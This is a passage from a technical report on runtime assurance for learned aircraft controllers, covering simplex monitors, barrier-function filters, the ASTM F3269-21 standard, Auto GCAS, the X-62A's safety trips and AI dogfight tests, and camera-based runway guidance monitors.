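Two unreliable controllers thus produced safe flights. With four aircraft, the networks alone were already safe. Black-box simplex let the aircraft pass much closer together and kept them nearer to their direct routes. A monitor that tests the actual next command can be less cautious than one with a fixed boundary. With 15 aircraft, the result looked like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one.

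The results depend on a simulation in which the aircraft moved exactly as the decision module's model predicted, without wind or sensor errors, and one system chose the commands for all of them. Mehmood and colleagues added such errors in a separate test with seven simple robots. The extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds there, but an F-16's motion is far more complicated than that of these robots.

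Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but that falls to less than four times faster for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. The controllers choose new commands every two seconds. In that time, the laptop could test only about seven seconds of flight, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Running out of time would not cause a collision, because the aircraft would follow their stored commands. In this experiment, however, they would begin by circling, and without enough computing power they might keep circling indefinitely.

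### Handing control back

In the original simplex design, once the backup takes over, the untrusted controller stays disabled until a person re-enables it. This hardly matters in a landing that lasts seconds, but it would spoil a long mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that retrains the network while the backup is in control and returns control to the network automatically.

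Their main example is a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance consists of 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for obstacles hidden between two sensors. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Without the gap between these two distances, the controllers could alternate many times a second at the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) likewise returns control only once the vehicle is safe and stable.

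While the backup drives, the computer simulates what the network's commands would have done and trains the network on the results, with a large penalty for commands that would have left the recoverable set. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it reached its target in 865 runs and gave an unrecoverable command in 100. After retraining, it reached its target in 970 and gave an unrecoverable command in 8. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations in which the network had failed. But all these runs used the same 12 obstacles, so the gain might be smaller with others.

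Retraining does not weaken the safety argument, which assumes nothing about the network, but it could teach the network to depend on its backup. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum while the backup replaced every unrecoverable command, and the networks learned from the replacements. When tested alone, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for the original bad command gave none. A good record behind a monitor is therefore weak evidence that a network flies well. What to train on is still an open question, since *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the backup's commands, which takes less computation because it requires no simulation.

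### Filters that alter commands

A switch either accepts a command or discards it. A barrier-function filter changes the command just enough to make it safe. With B and α as defined for the landing networks, it solves a small optimization problem in each cycle:

minimize ‖u − u*‖² subject to B′ + α(B) ≥ 0

Here u* is the command that the untrusted controller outputs, and u is the command that the filter sends, within the actuators' limits. If u* already satisfies the condition, the filter sends it unchanged.

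For the rocket that can brake at 10 m/s², the earlier barrier function becomes B = h − v²/20. With α(B) = kB, the filter requires a braking rate of at least

u ≥ 10 − 10kB/v

The constant k determines how gradually the filter acts. Suppose the untrusted controller has shut the engine down and the rocket is falling at 50 metres per second. With k = 1, the filter starts to intervene at 225 metres. At the same speed, it would require braking at 5 m/s² at 150 metres and the full 10 m/s² at 125 metres. With k = 10, it would not intervene until 135 metres, where the simplex monitor also switches, and would then go from allowing free fall to requiring full braking within 10 metres. A gentler filter has to start earlier, so filtering still has the drawbacks of caution.

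A filter may still need a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping one for cases where the optimization problem has no solution, which may happen, for example, after a gust pushes the vehicle outside the safe set. This barrier function also does not account for propellant. If the network hovers until the tanks are nearly dry, B stays positive and the filter does not intervene. To prevent this, B would have to describe every combination of height, speed and propellant from which a landing is possible. For a rocket short of propellant, the stored landing seems the better choice.

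### Unsafe transitions

Switching can cause trouble even if each controller is safe by itself. Hobbs and colleagues warn of chatter, in which the vehicle repeatedly crosses the switching boundary and the commands jump back and forth. Chatter wears out actuators and can make the vehicle unstable. Designers can prevent it by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the untrusted controller, as Phan and colleagues do, or by keeping the backup in charge until it has finished its manoeuvre.

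Another remedy is to change over gradually. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) sends the vehicle a weighted average of the two controllers' commands:

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

In ordinary simplex, one of the weights is 1 and the other is 0. Intermediate values give a smoother transition, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into it. A minimum-thrust limit is nonconvex for the same reason. Blending therefore needs its own safety check, whereas a switch always sends a command that one of the controllers produced.

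### Shared failures

The premise of independence is hard to satisfy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy gives little protection against design faults that learned components have in common. Simplex avoids part of this problem because the backup works differently from the network, but the two may still share sensors, a processor or a power supply. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash or an endless loop in one cannot stop the decision module.

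Sharing a sensor between the network and the monitor can make losing the aircraft much more likely. Suppose the network needs rescuing once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one rescue out of a million. If these events are independent, the aircraft is lost once in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures. Now suppose the network and the monitor both rely on one altimeter, which gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. The network acts on the wrong reading and the monitor can't detect the danger, so the aircraft is lost about once in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as often as the limit allows.

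The third premise also fails here, because the monitor no longer has the true state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial measurements is error-prone. Reconstruction is harder still when the monitor depends on a camera, as in runway guidance. Adding checks on sensor data does not always help. For example, ispace's first lunar lander crashed after a safeguard rejected a correct altitude reading.

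### Who checks the checker?

Simplex requires the monitor and backup to be verified instead of the network. Whether this is a gain depends on how much easier they are to verify. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked through this for a neural controller with a barrier-function filter under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they examined, they found two criteria that such a controller could not practically meet in the usual way. One requires a plan for verifying every function, and they conclude that an argument based on the filter can support it without restriction. The other requires evidence that the software does not contribute to hazards. The filter helps here only with the hazards it was designed to prevent, so one that prevents collisions with the ground provides no evidence about mid-air collisions.

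The filter also requires considerable evidence. The barrier functions alone require a model of the vehicle, limits on disturbances, known delays, a reviewed derivation, simulations and an analysis of extreme cases. Black-box simplex needs no verified backup, but it relies even more heavily on the decision module and its model of the vehicle.

All this is still much easier than explaining thousands of trained parameters, provided that the dangerous states are simple to describe. They are not simple for the learned spoiler controller discussed earlier. Its monitor would have to keep the spoilers from rising in flight, so it would need a trusted way to tell whether the aircraft has touched down, which is what the network was meant to work out. If engineers had a monitor that could do this reliably in a bounce, they would not need the network. Hobbs and colleagues similarly advise designers to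 use a simple controller if it meets the requirements and leave out runtime assurance, which adds cost and more components that can fail.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM, an international standards body, published its first standard for this kind of architecture in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring complex functions during design, including functions that lack the usual DO-178 evidence. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft, where a person can serve as the backup.

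The standard adds an input manager to the four parts of simplex that checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use them. This addresses the premise about knowing the state. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain two further requirements. First, the trusted parts must have the same assurance level as the function they protect, so if a network performs a level A function, its monitor, switch and backup must all be level A. Second, the designer must show that at every point where the network is allowed to operate, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the network to operate there.

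Individual clauses of the standard address the objections about switching. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, cites several of them. Exactly one source may control the output at any time, and the backup's command must be ready when the backup is selected. The design must also deal with delays and instability during transitions. The standard does not prescribe how to meet these requirements, and it gives no formula for the switching height and no preferred type of monitor. An applicant must still derive the height and defend the derivation to the authority.

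One advantage, according to ASTM, is that developers can update the untrusted function after approval with few changes to the approval itself. This would suit neural networks well, since developers retrain them often. ASTM's claim follows from the safety argument, as long as the new network stays within the physical limits assumed in the monitor's design.

NASA and ASTM differ on how much assurance the untrusted function still needs. The ASTM standard allows functions that have not gone through the traditional process, although it warns against using runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design". Brat and Pai recommend that the normal obligations continue to apply to the untrusted function. The earlier figures support their caution. If the trusted parts fail once in every million times they are needed, a network that needs them once every 1,000 hours just meets the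 limit of one loss in a billion hours. With the same monitor and backup, a network that needs them every hour exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000.

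## Monitors flown on F-16s: ground collision avoidance and the X-62A

Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor that can take control from the pilot. It follows the simplex pattern, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for research. Learned controllers, which the Air Force calls AI agents, have flown it since December 2022, with a person as the backup.

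### How Auto GCAS works

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit gave warnings and an instructor in another aircraft ordered the student three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

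Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of NASA slides, outline how such a system works:

1. Sensors measure the aircraft's own state and the state of the air around it.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its escape manoeuvre, with an allowance for error.
3. It scans a stored map for terrain that matters to this path and reduces the terrain to a simple profile, again with an allowance for error.
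4. If the escape path would come too close to the profile, and the data pass an integrity check, the computer commands the manoeuvre.
5. It alerts the pilot and records the event.

The computer predicts the backup's path, so it directly tests whether the aircraft is still in the recoverable set.

### Why it acts at the last moment

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists the requirements for Auto GCAS, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last.

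Doing no harm means the recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues list situations in which the system must not activate, including the failure of a subsystem, low speed, landing, and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Otherwise the system would detect every landing as a collision with the ground, and an aircraft that is slow or at a high angle of attack may stall if it pulls up hard. But the system does not protect the pilot in any of these situations.

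The second requirement matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that early activations and false alarms disrupt pilots and damage their trust in the system. Auto GCAS therefore acts only after a human pilot would have acted. The 2025 design applies a similar idea mathematically by requiring at least one control to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the terrain, because a recovery that needs less than full control could have started later.

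How can a system wait longer than a pilot would and still save the aircraft? It can pull harder. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the real system. Suppose an F-16 is diving at an angle γ of 45 degrees and a constant speed v of 200 metres per second (about 390 knots). If the wings produce n times the aircraft's weight in lift, the height lost while pulling out of the dive is

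(v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 5 g pull, with n = 5, takes about 290 metres. A pilot who prefers a gentler 3 g pull needs about 560 metres, and so has to start 1.9 seconds earlier. The automatic system can use those 1.9 seconds to see whether the pilot reacts. If the aircraft first has to spend two seconds rolling upright, it loses another 280 metres, and the system has to act at about 570 metres.

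Waiting this long leaves little margin for errors in the map or the measured position, or for a weaker pull-up than predicted. A designer whose first priority was preventing collisions would add more margin and accept more false alarms.

### Saves and misses

According to the U.S. Air Force, the development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups resembled real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works once it begins, but weaker evidence that the system begins it whenever it should.

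The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This appears to be the latest official count, though the AFRL page that gives it, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is undated. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those deaths. That would be about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019.

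There seems to be no public list of crashes that Auto GCAS should have prevented but did not, so nobody outside the programme can compare its misses with its saves. AFRL's estimate implies that some ground collisions will still happen.

This work also led to the ASTM standard for runtime assurance. Hook and Skoog recall that when the FAA heard about the work, the reaction was that they had found "the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM then formed a working group to write the standard.

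However, the record does not apply directly to learned controllers. Trained fighter pilots rarely need a backup to keep them from hitting the ground, and as the earlier calculation of failure rates showed, the more often a controller needs its backup, the more reliable that backup must be.

### The safety trips of the X-62A

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has long used it to test experimental controllers. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot.

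The Air Force had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it added computing power for learned agents in 2022. No change was needed because the trips depend on what the aircraft is doing, regardless of the type of controller. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still seem to be going badly at first and then slowly improve. But he said every test with the agents counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

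Public accounts do not list all the limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what such trips may monitor: angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor (lift as a multiple of weight), roll rate, and the positions and speeds of the control surfaces. The limits confine experiments to part of the F-16's performance range, leaving the safety pilot room to recover when a trip occurs.

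### Dogfights with learned agents

The agents came partly from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. According to DARPA (2023), an agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. Defense News reports that the agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, but had not yet learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet or the rules for combat training.

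An agent gets no reward for protecting a simulated airframe that cannot break. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the team added the structural limits before the live flights and moved each kind of test to the real aircraft only after simulations showed that the test was routinely safe.

The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Engineers learned to load new agents from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. But the public accounts give no measurements of how the agents' flying differed between the simulator and the aircraft.

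Sources disagree about which flights make up ACE's 21. Defense News counts all flights from December 2022 to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights. Both seem to rely on the same press briefing, and the Defense News version is more likely because Kohler gives 21 as the total. AFRL counts 12 flights in the first half of December 2022 alone, but these also served an AFRL programme, so some may not be among the 21.

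Defense News reported that the safety pilots never had to take over. Kohler makes the narrower claim that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither statement shows how often a safety trip ended a test, because a trip hands over control without anyone touching the switch.

There were also too few flights to show that takeovers would be rare. If each flight had the same chance of needing one, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a chance of up to 13 percent per flight. The software kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system. They are better evidence for the testing method than for any one agent, and Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, described their purpose in similar terms. Hefron and the Test Pilot School's commandant declined to say how often the agents won.

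### A filter that shares control

A safety trip interrupts the flight and usually ends the test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less disruptive monitor, called Guardrails, that engineers flew on the X-62A in September 2024. The untrusted controller was again a person, a test pilot told to try to break the limits.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

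λ = e^(−βh)

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to matter. If β is 1, the backup's share λ is 5 percent at h = 3 and 37 percent at h = 1. At h = 0 it is 100 percent, so the pilot has no influence.

This answers the earlier objection that a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the mixture leads toward danger, h shrinks and the backup's share grows. By the time h reaches zero, the backup is flying alone, from a state where it can still keep the aircraft safe. The proof holds only if the aircraft moves as the model predicts.

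The 14 tests covered limits on altitude, load factor and position. The position limit was a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to fly along the geofence while the pilot tried to roll toward it. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit.

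Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some of them. Guardrails kept the commanded load factor within the limit, but the real aircraft overshot the command, which the simple model did not predict. A slightly lower limit on the command would probably have kept the measured load factor within its limit too.

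In the tests, the aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing toward an altitude limit, as the backup's share of control rose and fell. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing, but the engineers wanted the pilot to keep some control even near the limit. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails did not monitor speed. The design should work with a learned agent in the pilot's place, since the theorem makes almost no assumptions about the pilot, but these flights did not test it with one.

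### A hazard analysis of formation flying

Engineers need to know what could go wrong before they can choose monitors. In their 2022 study, Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft.

In their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts examine every command and message that passes between the parts of the system, including the people. For each one, they ask what would happen if it never came, came in the wrong situation, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. The analysis can therefore find accidents in which every component works as designed.

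Three monitors would protect the flight:

| Monitor | What it checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Distance to the lead aircraft, edge of the permitted airspace | Changes the network's command to the nearest safe one |
| Safety trips | The aircraft's own state, such as speed and angle of attack | Disconnect the network and the filter, and hand control to the pilot |
| Safety pilot | The same dangers as the filter, and conditions that no automatic monitor covers | Takes control |

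The layers can interfere with each other. To avoid the lead aircraft, the filter may command a maneuver hard enough to set off a safety trip and end the test. The filter therefore has to stay within the trip limits by some margin, which the study does not specify. A pilot or engineer may also need to redraw the geofence in flight. The analysis showed that the system must check the new boundary before using it, because the filter cannot keep the aircraft inside a boundary that is already too close.

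Some desirable conditions are hard to turn into strict limits. Flying briefly through the lead aircraft's jet wash may do no harm, for example, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues call such conditions soft safety constraints. When the aircraft is within 500 feet of the lead, the network should keep it at or below the lead's altitude, with its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Engineers would train the network to satisfy these constraints, but the filter would not enforce them, so the safety pilot would have to decide when a violation had become dangerous.

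One of these soft constraints is that the X-62A should stay below the lead aircraft, because otherwise the pilot can't keep the lead in sight and act as a backup. The network, the filter and the trips all receive the same reports of the lead's position, so if a report is wrong, the pilot's view through the canopy is the only independent check. No automatic monitor enforces this constraint, so the pilot has to notice when the lead is about to disappear from view.

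In the study's design, the pilot's request to take control also passes through the component that runs the safety trips. A fault in that component could disable both protections, unless the pilot has another way to disconnect the network. Kohler writes that safety pilots on the X-62A can disengage the AI independently.

Pilots can also fail, and the study lists the causes as distraction, overload, fixation on a target, disorientation, and loss of consciousness from high g. An agent that turns hard enough could therefore make its backup pilot lose consciousness. This is one reason the automatic trips should include a limit on load factor.

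### Flights in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, The Aviationist reported that Lockheed Martin had tested missile-evasion AI on the X-62A, with test pilots on board to disengage it if necessary. The aircraft was receiving an upgrade that included a new radar. In April, learned agents carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). They steered by live data from an infrared sensor. The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

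A second set of tests that month put a third-party developer's agent on the aircraft. The tests also covered improved safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned agent had also flown a standard F-16, converted under a programme called VENOM, without changes to the jet's core software. The pilot on board uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA does not mention an equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips, although the converted F-16s may well have some automatic protection. A follow-on programme will use them to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range.

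### Bad decisions inside the safe envelope

Auto GCAS and the safety trips work because they monitor things that an aircraft can measure well. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position and motion, a terrain map, and a prediction of the aircraft's path over the next few seconds. The trips need less, since most of their limits apply to the aircraft's current state.

Auto GCAS and trips of the kind that Hobbs and colleagues describe each miss dangers that the other covers. A jet flying straight and level toward a mountainside can be well within every limit on speed, load factor and angle of attack, so the trips would not react, but Auto GCAS would pull it up. Auto GCAS would not intervene if an agent overstressed the airframe at 30,000 feet. Neither prevents mid-air collisions, which need a separate system. In a 2015 test on the same aircraft, with a conventional formation-flying controller, engineers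 had such a system on board but only recorded when it would have acted, and the human pilot remained the main protection.

A monitor that only checks limits on the aircraft's motion cannot detect a bad decision that leads to safe flying. An agent might intercept the wrong aircraft, follow a false infrared signal, or leave a fight in which it was supposed to protect someone, all while flying smoothly. To catch the first mistake, a monitor would have to decide which aircraft to intercept, which is the hard part of the agent's job. A monitor for the learned spoiler controller has the same problem.

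A safety pilot can catch some of these mistakes, but the pilot's advantage depends on seeing and understanding what is going on. It shrinks when events move fast, or when the target is beyond visual range and the pilot has to rely on the same sensors as the agent. In the 2023 dogfights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, which seems likely for nose-to-nose passes, a pilot on a collision course at that distance would have had 1.1 seconds to notice and react.

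### Can the backup work without a pilot on board?

The pull-up in Auto GCAS would suit an uncrewed aircraft well. It is a fixed manoeuvre that requires no judgement, and with nobody on board the aircraft could pull up as hard as its airframe allows. The manoeuvre only covers the next few seconds, though, so something must still decide where the aircraft goes afterwards.

The X-62A's safety trips can stabilize the aircraft automatically, but they depend on a pilot to take over afterward. An operator on the ground could do part of that job. The Aviationist describes a video of the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter from Anduril, in which a control room assigns it tasks such as patrolling between set points and returning to base. These tasks leave an operator time to think, but a close dogfight would leave hardly any, and the radio link adds delay and may fail. Hobbs and colleagues list lost communication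 as a possible cause of a collision even with a pilot on board.

Hook and Skoog propose a design for drones that divides the pilot's safety work among automatic monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and emergency landings. Each monitor can request a manoeuvre, which a conventional autopilot flies. When requests conflict, a component they call the "moral compass" selects the one with the most serious consequence at stake, and ranks human life above the vehicle. If the engine fails over a town, for example, such a system might cross an airspace boundary to reach an empty field.

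Small monitors are easier to verify than one large one, but the rules for choosing between them need verification too. Six monitors form 15 pairs that could conflict, and more than two monitors may be active at once. Hook and Skoog planned to test the design on a drone weighing up to 115 pounds, and the flight-test equipment still included a radio for a safety pilot.

Engineers can copy the pilot's listed duties this way, but not the pilot's ability to notice a problem that nobody listed. For the soft constraints in the formation-flying study, someone would have to decide exactly how much jet wash is too much and find a way to measure it. The study's own version keeps the aircraft 50 feet away from the path the lead flew over the last minute, which the study describes as an oversimplification.

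Replacing the pilot with an automatic backup would also change what the developer has to prove. In a hazard analysis, the developer can assume that a pilot will respond correctly to a recognizable warning. That assumption does not extend to an automatic backup, which under the ASTM standard needs the same assurance level as the function it protects.

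## Camera-based runway guidance, where the monitor cannot see the true state

Camera-based runway guidance lacks the reliable measurements of position and motion that Auto GCAS and the X-62A's safety trips use. A neural network estimates where the aircraft is, and a monitor that relies on the same estimate cannot detect when it is wrong.

### From image to steering command

Boeing has developed an experimental taxiing system around a network called TaxiNet. A camera on the aircraft photographs the pavement ahead. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its heading and the centreline). *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer version whose estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees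 on 11,108 test images.

A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the rule

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the cross-track error in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. (The first author is not the Katz of Reluplex.) An aircraft that is parallel to the centreline but 2 metres to one side steers back at about 1.5 degrees.

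For landing, the network usually finds known points in the image, such as the four corners of the runway. A conventional program then calculates the camera's position and orientation from where those points appear. Engineers can verify this program like any other software, but they cannot verify the network that way.

### A requirement that nobody can write

An ACAS Xu property covers ranges of five measured quantities, so engineers can write it as a formula. The matching requirement for TaxiNet would be that the estimated offset is within, say, one metre of the true offset for every image of a runway. Writing this as a formula would require a definition of "image of a runway" and the true offset for each such image.

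Katz and colleagues point out that verifying a camera-based controller means defining every combination of pixels that looks like a runway. Their network takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, nearly all of them noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe the underlying difficulty as the lack of a mathematical model connecting the aircraft's position to the camera image. Light, weather and marks on the pavement also change the image, so position alone does not determine it.

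Engineers can still verify a weaker property, robustness to small changes in the pixels of a given image. This covers camera noise, but not a shadow, which changes many pixels by a lot. In practice, developers specify the task through labelled training images, typically without any formal requirements, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath note in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

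### NASA's taxiing tests

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, tested a centreline-tracking network of this kind in the flight simulator X-Plane. They chose the tests with SYSAI, a NASA software tool that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next conditions to try, mostly near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe runs. Each run down the runway takes about three minutes, so choosing tests well saves a lot of time.

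A run counted as a success if the aircraft never strayed more than a set distance from the centreline. With a limit of 40 feet, about half the runs succeeded in clear conditions at 9 a.m., and runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started right of it. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, and all stayed within 50.

Success rates were satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a follow-up study by He and Schumann, reports that all the training images came from 9 a.m.

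The engineers simulated dirt on the lens with a black square. The square was harmless in most positions but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, areas which the network may use to locate the centreline. A second network was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

The engineers turned these findings into rules for a monitor called R2U2, which checks statements about how signals change over time. For example:

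- The aircraft must not be near the right edge and still pointing right for more than 10 seconds.
- The network's estimates must not jump around, or stay frozen for long.
- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- If dirt covers a sensitive part of the image, the less sensitive network takes over.

The time limit looks too generous, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m. The rule about the right edge has a more basic weakness, because it relies on the network's estimate of the aircraft's position. If the network wrongly places a drifting aircraft on the centreline, the rule will not detect the drift.

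The choice between the two networks has the same flaw. One network is more accurate on the left side of the runway and the other on the right, but the monitor uses a network's estimate to decide which side the aircraft is on. The design includes a navigation component such as GPS, but the engineers treat its measurements as unverified.

Retraining can remove the failures that testing finds. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures of Boeing's system in the same simulator and eliminated several by retraining the network. The monitor is still needed for failures that no one has found.

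### Collins Aerospace's independent monitors

Collins Aerospace built its taxiing demonstration around monitors that do not use the network's estimate. According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, three of them estimate the cross-track error by conventional means:

- The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements.
- A computer-vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns.
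- An inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements, for use when neither of the others is available.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence. If the predicted stopping point is too far from the centreline, the system slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down first shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to resume normal taxiing.

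To test the monitors, Collins deliberately trained networks poorly. One network learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., while another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Each demonstration was a single run, so the results don't establish a success rate.

The monitors are not fully independent of the camera or of each other. Fog would affect edge detection as well as the network. The GPS monitor also takes position corrections from the vision monitor, so an error in the vision monitor can pass to it. The inertial monitor drifts quickly. For example, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would produce a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

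### A landing network that predicts its own errors

A monitor can also use the network's own estimate of how wrong it may be. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained such a network at Stanford with support from Airbus, using about 10,000 images of runway approaches. For each runway corner, the network outputs a position in the image and a standard deviation σ in each direction.

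For a single coordinate with error e, the standard training penalty is

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The penalty is high when σ is too small or too large for the error, and on average it is lowest when σ matches the typical error. The formula in the paper gives the second term twice the weight needed for this, which would push σ down to about 71 percent of the right value. This may be a misprint, but the trained network was in fact slightly overconfident.

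The corner positions were off by 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average, depending on which standard network the team started from. The team checked the calibration by comparing the predicted σ with the actual errors on images it had set aside. About 95 percent of errors should be smaller than 2σ, but only about 90 percent are if the correct σ is 20 percent larger than predicted. The team suggests widening every σ by about that much for safety-critical use.

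A second check tests whether the four corners fit together. It adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its σ, square the results and add them up, with a correction for the fitting.

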